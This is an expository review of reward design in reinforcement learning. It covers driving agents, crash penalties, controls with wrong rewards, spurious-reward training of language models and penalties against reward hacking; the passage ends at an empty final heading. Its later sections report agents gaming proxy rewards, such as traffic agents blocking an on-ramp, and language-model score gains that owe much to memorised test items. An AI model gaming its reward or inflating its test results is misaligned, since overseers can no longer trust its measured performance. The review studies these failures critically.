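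The experiment also changed two properties of the reward at once. Squared speed is less informative than the original reward and has a wider range, and either change could have hurt DQfD. The paper doesn't include training runs on two other rewards that together would have largely separated these effects. One is plain speed, which is almost as uninformative as squared speed but has a narrower range. The other is the original reward with its speed term squared, which is informative but has a wide range.

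The experiment also did not test whether an agent can discover from squared speed that crashing lowers its reward. The agents learned from a recording of a competent driver, with perhaps 3,000 random actions mixed in, and could not try actions themselves. The paper does not specify whether the recorded driver had trained on the original reward. If it had, its driving already included the lane-keeping that squared speed leaves out, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

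So the test supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on one track in one simulator, NAC could still learn from good demonstrations when their rewards were uninformative and badly scaled, and DQfD as set up there could not.

### Correcting the agent while it learns

A recording made in advance also covers only the places the driver went, and the agent will go elsewhere. In more recent methods, a person responds to the agent's own driving, so the new information is about the states where the agent makes mistakes.

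Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine such responses with a proxy reward. In their method, ICoPro, the agent drives for a while, and then a person reviews short segments of its driving. The person may name a better action for one moment in a segment or leave the segment alone. The agent first trains on all the corrections so far, using the same kind of margin loss as DQfD. It then trains on the proxy reward by Q-learning, keeping the margin loss. During this stage, it also treats the actions a slightly older copy of its network would choose as corrections, which keeps its policy from changing too abruptly and reduces the number of human corrections it needs.

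The reward and the person are probably wrong about different situations. A reward that ignores lanes can't teach an agent to stay in its lane, but a person's corrections can. A careless correction matters less if the reward penalizes the crash it would cause.

In most of the tests, a trained agent took the person's place and corrected at most 1% of the steps. In Atari games, the proxy reward was only the sign of each change in the score, so a large gain counted the same as a small one. These are average game scores with the larger of two limits on corrections. "Corrections alone" is ICoPro without the Q-learning stage.

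| Game | Simulated corrector | Proxy reward alone | Corrections alone | DQfD, adapted to corrections | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 42 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,155 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,814 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,734 | 3,188 |

In each of these games the combination did better than either source of information alone. With the smaller budget, however, ICoPro scored 17,863 in Hero, less than the 19,414 achieved with the proxy reward alone. The simulated corrector also had an advantage over a person, because it used its own Q-values to find and correct the step where the agent's action fell furthest short.

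Jiang and colleagues also ran a driving test in which people gave 500 corrections on a simulated highway. The proxy reward was −1 for a crash and nothing else, so it did not reward speed. The car trained with both this reward and the corrections averaged a speed of 29.0 and crashed in 22% of its drives. A network that only copied the same corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%. Adding even this very sparse reward nearly halved the crash rate, though 22% is still high.

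ICoPro relies on a fixed margin, so it might have the same trouble with squared speed as DQfD. These experiments can't show whether it does, because Jiang and colleagues never tested the margin with rewards in the hundreds. They scaled the richer proxy rewards to between −1 and 1 on the highway, and used only the signs of rewards in Atari.

### Learning from takeovers without a reward

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a driving agent without a reward in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. A person watches the agent drive and can take over at any moment by pressing a button. While the person drives, the program records both the person's action and the action the agent would have taken. It then trains the network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the agent's action a value of −1.

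These labels cover only the moments when the person took over. To extend them to the rest of the drive, the program uses bootstrapping with no reward:

target = γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

With γ = 0.99, an action that leads straight to a state with a value of 1 gets a target of 0.99, and one 50 steps earlier gets about 0.61. The agent therefore learns to value actions that lead to situations where the person showed it what to do. Because the agent learns without a reward, it avoids the problems of uninformative and badly scaled rewards, and the labels keep the values small.

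The more obvious design of rewarding the person's actions with +1 and the agent's rejected actions with −1 fails, Peng and colleagues explain, because a rejected action never takes effect. The state that would have followed is unknown, so the program cannot compute a target for the action. Only the +1 for the person's actions remains, and an agent that maximises it should drive badly all the time so that the person keeps taking over. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

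In four environments, including driving in Grand Theft Auto V, the method with values of +1 and −1 learned much faster and performed better than TD3 trained on a reward. It requires a person's continuous attention during training. The agent's only measure of success is the person's behaviour, so nothing in the method encourages it to drive faster than the person would.

The fixed values also make it hard to add a reward back. Jiang and colleagues, who worked from an earlier publication of the method, adapted it to their corrections and tested it with and without the proxy reward. With the larger budget, adding the reward raised the score in Boxing from 8 to 13, but lowered it in Hero from 8,503 to 7,729 and in Ms. Pac-Man from 1,686 to 920. All of these scores were well below ICoPro's. They attribute these results to the fixed values, which cannot adapt to rewards of different sizes. For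 example, if the rewards imply that a good action is worth 30, a label that fixes its value at 1 contradicts them.

This is the closest experimental support for the idea that large Q-values made DQfD's margin too small to matter, since it shows a fixed number conflicting with values that depend on the reward. But a label that fixes the value itself is a much stricter constraint than a margin, which sets only a minimum difference between two values. DQfD, adapted to the same corrections and proxy rewards, scored 42 in Boxing and 17,814 in Hero, so a fixed margin can work well when the rewards are small.

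Larger driving systems have also used both demonstrations and rewards. In Shi and colleagues' camera-based model, the agent first learned from demonstrations, but it succeeded on the test routes only after it had also learned from a route-completion reward.

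## Does a crash need a penalty of its own?

Gao and colleagues dropped the damage penalty for their squared-speed test, so a car that crashed lost only the reward it could no longer earn. People who want the reward to express the designer's intent disagree with people who want a simple reward about whether that loss is enough.

Knox and colleagues would expect an agent without a crash penalty to take too many risks, because the future reward it loses by crashing doesn't account for damage or injury. But Jaeger and colleagues would expect that loss to be enough to discourage crashes, and would expect a large penalty to teach an agent early in training not to move. The lost reward also grows as the agent improves, unlike a fixed penalty.

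### A racing agent with no crash penalty

The most direct test comes from *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO to train a small simulated car on a walled track. The car had no map, no brake and no measurement of its own speed. At each step it received 170 distances to whatever lay in front of it, and chose a steering angle and a throttle T between 0 and 1. The reward was 5T², minus 2 whenever the steering jumped from one extreme to the other. Touching a wall ended the episode, with no penalty.

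Speed does not appear in this reward, but Sivashangaran and colleagues argue that steady throttle stands for it. In their simulator, the motor's speed v changes at a rate of

20T − (0.01v² + 0.2v)

where the part in brackets is drag and rolling resistance. At a steady speed the rate is zero, so T = (0.01v² + 0.2v)/20, and a car needs more throttle to hold a higher speed. When v is large, the v² term dominates, so T² grows as v⁴. At the speeds in training, the growth was slower than that. With these constants, full throttle holds v at 35.8, and half that speed needs a throttle of 0.34, so doubling the speed multiplies the reward by about 8.7 instead of 16.

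Throttle doesn't reliably indicate speed when the car is speeding up or slowing down. A car that starts from rest at full throttle immediately earns the maximum reward of 5. A car pressed against a wall at full throttle would earn the same, so this reward only works if contact ends the episode.

Sivashangaran and colleagues trained two more agents for comparison, one with a reward of 5T and one with 5T² and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Each agent then attempted ten laps on the training track and on two tracks it had not trained on. These are the average lap times.

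| Reward | Training track | First unseen track | Second unseen track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5T², no crash penalty | 52.33 s | 33.53 s | 23.61 s |
| 5T, no crash penalty | 52.90 s | 34.67 s | 25.11 s |
| 5T², −1 for a crash | 53.63 s | 37.53 s (one lap only) | No laps |

On the training track, the penalised agent was only 2.5% slower than the agent without a penalty, but on the unseen tracks it completed one lap out of twenty. Sivashangaran and colleagues explain that a penalty makes the agent prioritise avoiding crashes over driving fast, so the car keeps too far from the walls and explores the limits of its grip less thoroughly. That explains slow laps better than it explains the agent's failure to finish laps on the unseen tracks.

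Sivashangaran and colleagues also trained an agent with SAC on the unpenalised 5T² reward. Its laps averaged 59.58 seconds on the training track and 38.88 on the first unseen track. On the second, it finished four of the ten laps, averaging 29.01 seconds. The PPO agent held full throttle for the whole training lap and averaged a reward of 5, while the SAC agent sometimes eased off the throttle and averaged 4.68. The researchers attribute this to SAC's entropy bonus, since a car that keeps varying its actions needs more room beside a wall. Switching from PPO to SAC slowed the average lap on the training track by 7.25 seconds, compared with 1.30 for adding the penalty.

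### Can a penalty of 1 do so much?

The discount factor was 0.99, so the expected return at full throttle is 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. A crash already forfeits up to 500, and the penalty of 1 raises the maximum loss to 501, an increase of 0.2%.

Such a small increase should barely change the agent's choices. Suppose a risky line through a bend lets the car hold full throttle instead of half throttle for one step, which earns 3.75 more reward. The risk is worth taking if the chance of a crash is below 3.75/500, or 0.750%. With the penalty, the limit is 3.75/501, or 0.749%. The penalty matters more at the start of training, when the agent expects less future reward, but even then a car at half throttle earns 1.25 in one step, which is more than the penalty.

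The three rewards also have the same best policy on the training track. The PPO agent drove round it at full throttle without crashing. At full throttle, T and T² are both 1, and a car that never crashes never incurs the penalty, so it receives 5 at every step under all three rewards. The differences in lap time must therefore come from how the training went.

Chance could explain much of them. Sivashangaran and colleagues do not mention repeating any training run with a different random seed. Their best agent's lap times had a standard deviation of only 0.034 seconds, but this shows how consistently one trained agent drives, and another training run might have produced an agent that drives differently. The same agent crashed after three laps when they tested it at 10 million training steps, and its reward dropped sharply at about 13.5 million before recovering. They saved a copy of each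 comparison agent every 5 million steps, for up to 50 million steps, and used the best copy, so luck in a single copy could also affect the ranking.

The study is good evidence that this car did not need a crash penalty. The unpenalised agent completed all 30 laps and later drove a real one-tenth-scale car about 12% faster than a human driver on three small tracks. The evidence that a penalty does harm is much weaker. To test that, someone would have to train several agents at each of several penalty sizes, such as 1, 50 and 500.

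The training track was also an easy test of whether losing future reward is enough to deter crashes. The car's top speed was 1.89 metres per second, so it never had to slow down for a corner. In the earlier corner example, by contrast, the agent had to give up reward before it could gain any. The agent on the training track still learned something about slowing down, perhaps from its 15,747 collisions. When Sivashangaran and colleagues made the throttle six times as strong after training, the agent eased off in corners and lapped the track in 25.63 seconds.

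Their reward does contain one explicit penalty, for jerking the steering from one extreme to the other. A real car would lose its balance if it did this, but the simulated car suffered no consequences, so they had to add the penalty themselves. Some simulators also leave out most of the harmful effects of a crash.

### Cars that restart at once

In *Continuous-action Reinforcement Learning for Playing Racing Games* (Holubar and Wiering, 2020), a car that leaves the track immediately restarts from zero speed in the middle of the last checkpoint it passed. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by its top speed. Leaving the track therefore reduces the reward only while the car regains its speed. If that takes five steps, with rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 1, the loss is about 2.6 at the paper's discount factor of 0.9.

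Holubar and Wiering add a penalty of 10 for leaving the track. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the penalty lowers a car's return by as much as ending its episode at full speed would. They consider the penalty necessary only because their cars restart immediately. They point out that a real robot stuck against a wall would lose reward without any penalty. They did not train a car without the penalty, so their claim that it is necessary is untested.

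The penalty did not stop the cars from driving. Holubar and Wiering compared PPO with Sampled Policy Gradient (SPG), which tries out several actions on the critic and trains the actor towards the one with the highest estimated value. In episodes of 200 steps, with a maximum total reward of 200, the best version of SPG averaged 141 and the best version of PPO 124. SPG beat PPO only when it could learn from stored experience. Without stored experience, SPG scored about 92 to 101, against about 120 for PPO.

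### Counting the time a crash costs

The cars of Honda and colleagues also drive on after a crash. Their method, ReBound, which treats the crash and the recovery as one long step, charges the car for the time it lost as well as a penalty proportional to its speed. If the recovery takes n steps, the target for the action that caused the crash is

target = r + γ¹⁺ⁿ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state in which the agent takes over again. The car earns nothing during the recovery, and each step of it discounts the later rewards once more.

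The discount factor was 0.99, and in one analysis the average recovery took 38 steps, just under two seconds. The return far from any collision was about 26. Suppose the car hits a wall at 3 metres per second, receives a penalty of 3, and has an expected return of 26 again after it recovers. Honda and colleagues compared three ways of treating the crash. The last column shows how much each loses compared with driving on safely, which is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 26 = 26.0.

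| Treatment of the crash | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| It ends the episode | −3 | 29.0 |
| The recovery takes 38 steps | −3 + 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 14.6 | 11.4 |
| The recovery counts as instant | −3 + 0.99 × 26 = 22.7 | 3.3 |

Ending the episode overstates the loss by 17.6, because the car actually drives on and earns more reward. Honda and colleagues call this difference a hidden collision penalty. The penalty is larger when the car recovers faster, because more of the later reward is then missing from the target.

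When training treated recovery from a crash as instant, the cars crashed in every test drive on all three simulated tracks. The explicit penalty equaled the reward from only ten steps, or half a second, of driving at the speed of impact, which was too little. Ending the episode at the crash took away the most reward, yet those cars still crashed in 70% to 87% of their test drives. Cars trained with the full ReBound method crashed in 3% to 33% of theirs.

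So a larger loss did not always make the cars safer. Honda and colleagues think this is because a small network cannot represent a sudden drop in value. When a crash ends the episode, the return falls almost to zero just before the wall, and their network smoothed out this drop. With ReBound, the return falls by only about a third, and the network matched this smaller drop more closely.

Without reward centering, cars trained with the correct recovery time still crashed in 97% and 93% of test drives on the two larger circuits, almost as often as cars trained as if recovery were instant. ReBound's trained networks also discounted later reward too little after long recoveries. After a recovery of 640 steps, that reward kept 31% of its value, when it should have kept less than 0.2%.

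On a real track, the ReBound car averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for a car trained to treat each crash as the end of the episode. This comparison is based on one training run per method.

### When a penalty stops the car

A short calculation shows how large a penalty can be before an agent does better by staying parked. Suppose a car earns F per step and has a probability q of crashing at each step. A crash ends the episode and costs P. The value V of driving is then

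V = F − qP + γ(1 − q)V, so V = (F − qP)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Staying parked is worth 0, so driving is better only if P is less than F/q. The discount factor doesn't affect this limit.

In the squared-throttle simulator, a beginner that drives at half throttle earns 1.25 per step. If it crashes about once every 50 steps, any crash penalty above 62.5 makes parking the better choice. An expert that earns 5 per step and crashes once in 10,000 steps would keep driving under any penalty below 50,000. A penalty of 1,000 would therefore stop the beginner but not the expert, and the beginner would never get the practice it needs to become an expert. A beginner that can slow down may not have to park, because driving slowly may reduce q more than it reduces F.

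If the reward does not reward driving, F is 0 and any crash penalty makes parking the best policy. In *DriveMind*, agents trained with a collision-only reward averaged 0.37 km/h with SAC and 0.43 km/h with PPO, and never reached a destination.

A short horizon can have the same effect. Honda and colleagues tested a planner that does not learn. It looks one second ahead and picks the controls with the highest predicted reward, using the same reward as their other cars. On the smallest track, it stopped in front of walls and never crashed, but its average return was 7.6, compared with 139.7 for ReBound. Driving at the speed limit for one second earns at most 6, so a penalty of 3 is half the maximum reward the planner can predict over its horizon.

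### The smallest penalty that is always enough

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are. They studied tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. They call their answer the Minmax penalty. Unless the worst ordinary reward is already lower, its size is

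(R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D is the longest average time to finish among policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when every action has a deterministic result, and close to 0 when the outcome is mostly luck. A longer task needs a larger penalty because the agent can avoid more bad steps by ending the episode early.

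In the paper's example, an agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step gives a reward of −1. The unsafe route has the higher total reward, so the agent takes it. The rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2, and C is 1 because nothing is random, so the formula gives a penalty of 2. This matches the example, where the agent chooses the goal once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

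The Minmax penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe, but it is often much larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they state that with any smaller penalty the best policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards. If reaching the goal earns 10, the agent gets 9 by going there and −1 by taking the unsafe route, so it needs no extra penalty, but the formula now gives 22.

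An agent cannot easily work out D and C from experience, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead set the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. For the squared-throttle car, this would be about 500, not 1. In a small grid world with a pool of lava, they found that large penalties slowed the agent's learning.

This penalty might also grow without limit when the car is fast. Once the car can no longer avoid the wall, the estimated value of its state falls by the size of the penalty. This widens the difference between the highest and lowest values, which raises the penalty again.

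### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer set a limit on how often something bad may happen instead of choosing the size of its penalty. A common method subtracts λ times the number of violations from the reward. The program raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Each crash still reduces the agent's reward, but the designer no longer has to guess by how much.

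In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur used a related method for vehicles in video games at Ubisoft, where one hand-written reward had reached almost 400 lines of code. The designer describes each unwanted behaviour as a yes-or-no condition and sets the maximum share of time it may occur. The program then gives more weight to avoiding any behaviour that exceeds its limit. The main reward gains weight only once the car is within its limits.

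Brodeur's cars had to follow a path at a target speed. After a few hours of training, they were meeting every limit by turning round and driving away from the destination, because the condition about the path covered only their sideways distance from it. Adding a condition on progress along the path fixed the problem. Using limits meant Brodeur didn't have to choose weights, but he still had to think of every outcome that mattered, as Knox and colleagues say reward designers should.

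Constrained methods can also break the limits they are given. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They set the limit to zero, but the constrained methods still often broke it. The robot with the learned penalty reached its goals with fewer violations.

### When lost future reward is enough

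Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a condition that nearly settles the question for the best policy. A fast car passes a point of no return, after which it will crash whatever it does. Let H be the largest number of steps from there to the crash. In their model, a crashed agent receives −C at every step for ever. They proved that the best policy never passes the point of no return if

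C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max is the highest reward for a step and r_min the lowest. They assume that every action has a certain result. On four simulated robots, agents with a penalty set this way had far fewer accidents than several other safe-learning methods, for comparable rewards.

If C is 0, a crashed car earns nothing more, which is the same as ending the episode without a penalty. The condition then becomes

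r_min > (1 − γᴴ) × r_max

For the proof to hold, r_min only has to be the least reward the car earns per step while it stays safe. So a crash needs no penalty beyond the lost future reward if the car can always keep driving safely at a high enough speed. The table gives this minimum speed as a share of top speed.

| Steps from the point of no return to the crash | Speed, γ = 0.99 | Squared speed, γ = 0.99 | Speed, γ = 0.9 | Squared speed, γ = 0.9 |
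|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 41% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 65% | 81% |
| 20 | 18% | 43% | 88% | 94% |

Squared speed makes the condition harder to meet than plain speed does, because it rewards slow, safe driving so little. A car that doesn't meet the condition may still drive safely without a crash penalty, since the condition is sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Meeting it also doesn't mean that an agent will find the safe policy quickly.

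A simple reward without a crash penalty is therefore reasonable for a racing game if a crash ends the episode or leaves the car stuck for a long time, γ is close to 1, and careful driving still earns a fair amount. If the car restarts at once or γ is low, the designer has to add a penalty or count the lost time properly.

The designer also needs a penalty or a limit when a crash harms something the reward does not measure. With γ = 0.99, the future reward lost in a crash is worth at most 100 steps at top speed, or 20 seconds at five steps a second. A game designer might accept that as the only penalty, but a crash that injures someone on a real road is far worse than 20 seconds of lost driving.

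## When an agent does well under a poor reward, what taught it?

NAC learned to drive from a recording of a competent driver, with squared speed as its only reward. Gao and colleagues took its success as a sign that the method can work with a less informative reward. But the agent could have learned to drive from the recorded actions themselves, since nearly all of them were good. The algorithm could also explain the result, if its updates favour recorded actions whatever the reward.

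Until we know which of these the agent learned from, we can't trust a comparison of methods very far. Suppose method A beats method B under squared speed. If A learned more from the reward, it should keep its lead when the recorded driver is worse, but if it only stuck more closely to the recording, it could lose that lead. NAC kept its lead over DQfD when the recorded driver made deliberate mistakes, but those tests used the original, more informative reward. NAC can evidently use a good reward, but the tests don't show that it learned anything from squared speed.

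To separate these explanations, a researcher can retrain the same algorithm on the same recording with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the original rewards. If the agent still drives well by the designer's measure, it probably didn't learn to do so from the original reward.

### NAC with every reward set to zero

Nobody seems to have run this control on NAC, so what follows is a calculation of the first step from NAC's update formulas.

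Suppose that every reward is zero and all nine Q-values start at zero. The value of each state is then

V = α ln(9 × e⁰) = α ln 9

The target for the recorded action is γα ln 9, which comes entirely from the entropy bonus the agent gets for having nine actions to choose from. The action's estimate is 0, so the error is also γα ln 9.

In a table, the actor update raises the recorded action by 8/9 of this error and lowers each of the other eight by 1/9. The critic has the same error, and its update raises all nine actions by 1/9 of it. With a learning rate of η, the total changes are

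recorded action: +ηγα ln 9

every other action: 0

With the paper's settings of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, γα ln 9 is about 0.22. If η is 1, this one update raises the probability of the recorded action from 11% to 52%, even though the agent received no reward. Repeated updates raise it to about 99%, if the drive never ends and the recording has one action for each state. With unlimited training, the probability would drift very slowly back towards 11%, because without rewards the entropy bonus favours choosing all actions equally often.

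The recorded action's estimated value rises because its target includes the entropy bonus from the next state, while the other actions have no targets. If all the estimates started above about 21.8, the first update would lower that value instead.

At 20 metres per second, the first target under squared speed is 400.22. A constant reward of 400 per step would give the same target, so early success does not show that squared speed was informative.

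However, the calculation does not explain why NAC succeeded. Soft Q-learning makes the same first update when all the estimates are zero, yet it failed to learn from the recording in Gao's tests. A neural network also shares weights between actions, so raising one estimate can raise the others. Only a training run could show how well NAC drives without a reward.

### Robots that learned from wrong rewards

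Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of control in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recordings, as NAC did in the squared-speed test. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using the true rewards and three wrong versions: zero at every step, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed.

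Many agents did well with the wrong rewards. The table gives the results by type of recording.

| Recordings | Results with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and a two-legged walker, where longer runs scored higher | Two algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally did well, and sometimes better than with the true reward |
| Expert runs of the walker and HalfCheetah | All five algorithms could reach expert level |
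| Hopper and walker, with a mixture of drivers of different skill | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Non-expert runs of HalfCheetah, all 1,000 steps long | Usually no better than copying the recording |
| 15 tasks for a robot arm | ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat copying |

In the robot-arm tasks, the agents learned to succeed even though failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones and therefore often earned more random reward in total.

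Li and colleagues attribute these results to both the algorithms and the recordings. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they assign low values to actions whose results the recordings do not show. The agent therefore tries to stay in recorded situations for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. If most ways of staying there are also good ways to do the task, the agent does well whatever the reward.

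A good driver's recording includes braking at the corner but never hitting the wall. With zero rewards, braking is worth 0. A pessimistic agent values hitting the wall below 0 because it isn't in the recording, so the agent brakes. If the reward is negative squared speed and γ = 0.9, braking is worth −3,700, so the agent brakes only if it assumes that hitting the wall is even worse. How pessimistic the agent has to be therefore depends on the size of the rewards.

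A pessimistic agent does more than copy, because it looks ahead. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues recorded runs towards a key, with pools of lava on the way. They ended each run that touched lava but let runs that reached the key stay there for ever. An agent that copied the recordings failed. A pessimistic agent reached the key under all three wrong rewards, because it avoided states with no recorded future, such as those where runs had ended in lava.

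How the researchers prepared the data may also have mattered. When they trained on wrong rewards, they removed the final steps of Hopper and walker runs that ended in a fall. If those steps had stayed in, an agent with reversed rewards might have preferred to fall to escape the negative rewards.

Li and colleagues also propose a measure of how much a recording helps by itself. They train an algorithm with each of the three wrong rewards, take the lowest true return J, and divide the best possible return J* by J* − J. If the best possible return is 100, a lowest return of 80 gives 100/20 = 5, and a lowest return of 20 gives 100/80 = 1.25. They recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, since a high score may come mostly from the recording.

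Li and colleagues' findings suggest that the Torcs recording could have taught NAC a lot, but their proof covers algorithms that are pessimistic enough, and they did not study NAC. NAC can lower the values of unrecorded actions, an effect related to pessimism. The Torcs driver also chose a random action 1% of the time, so the recording includes some bad actions. Li and colleagues warn that such recordings may not protect an agent from a wrong reward, even if copying them works well.

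### Language models that learned from coin tosses

An algorithm can also be biased when it learns from its own attempts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with GRPO, the method that rescales rewards within a group of answers. They replaced the usual reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with several that carried less information or none. The table shows how much each reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before this training.

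| The program rewards an answer if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues tested ten models, and the wrong rewards mostly failed to help those from the Llama and OLMo families. Wrong rewards also helped much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and rewards other than the correct ones changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

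Shao and colleagues suggest that training made the model rely more on a habit it already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. They also produced much of the gain without training, by making each answer begin with a promise to use Python. This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same change lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

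Even rewards set by a coin toss can strengthen a model's existing habits when GRPO clips its updates. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push a given choice up as often as down. But clipping discards any push that would move a choice's probability further beyond a set limit. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below the old probability. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to its lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes on this choice and no upward ones, which leaves a small bias in favour of what the model already does.

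When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. When every reward was zero, nothing changed, because GRPO then has no gradient. The right control therefore depends on the algorithm. A test for the bias from clipping in GRPO can use random rewards but not zero rewards, while NAC's entropy bonus has an effect even when every reward is zero.

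Other researchers soon questioned the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a standard prompt and a few worked examples. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat format considerably lowers the original model's score. They argue that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to that format.

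Wu and colleagues also found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both scored 0%. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. On these, the model improved steadily with correct rewards, trained unstably with random rewards and without a reliable gain, and quickly got worse with reversed rewards.

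This is good evidence that the MATH-500 gains overstate what the model learned. It is weaker evidence that memory caused them, because a habit that helps with MATH-500 problems may not help with long arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memory as the explanation, proposing that wrong rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

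In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping and said they need not reflect a real improvement in ability. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. A newer result also suggests that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training with random rewards raised the score of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training questions were strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The result was very different without the instruction, so the prompt supplied information that the reward did not. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

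Gao and colleagues ran their Torcs experiments on an oval track, where an agent could do well by memorizing what the recorded driver did at each bend. Testing the same agents on an unfamiliar track would show how much of their driving depends on this memorization.

### When earlier behaviour keeps a proxy useful

The rewards discussed so far contain little or no useful information. Squared speed probably contains some, since a good racing driver is usually fast. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies rewards like this, which are useful as long as the agent behaves in familiar ways.

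One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes cases where the reward was never related to the true reward, and cases where the agent is mediocre but still better than the base policy.

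One of their tasks is Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where automated cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a highway on-ramp. Average speed looks like a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Data from ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the problem, since human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. They use the χ² divergence to measure how far the new policy departs from the base policy. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. Suppose there are only two situations, normal driving and standing on the ramp, and the base policy spends 1% of its time on the ramp.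 The divergence is about 0.8 if the new policy spends 10% of its time there, and about 24 if it spends half its time there.

They also proved a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation, let g be the gain in the proxy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the agent could do worse than the base policy.

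The table shows the true rewards in three of their tasks. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules and its proxy leaves out their political cost. In the glucose task, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Each result is the median of five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
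| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual actions in each state | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times worse than the base policy, but training on the same proxy with the full penalty halved the loss. Penalising only unusual actions was less reliable, because small changes in action can add up. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

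Staying close to the base policy can also limit how much an agent improves. In the pandemic task, the penalised agent did only slightly better than the base policy, while an agent trained on the true reward did far better. The table also reports each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer with only the proxy would have to estimate the right strength.

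Their experiments included no offline algorithms, and their agents could act during training, whereas NAC in the squared-speed test could only learn from a recording. But the recording could have restrained NAC in a similar way, by keeping it near states where squared speed and good driving go together. In that case, both the reward and the recording would have contributed to what NAC learned.

### Controls for the squared-speed test

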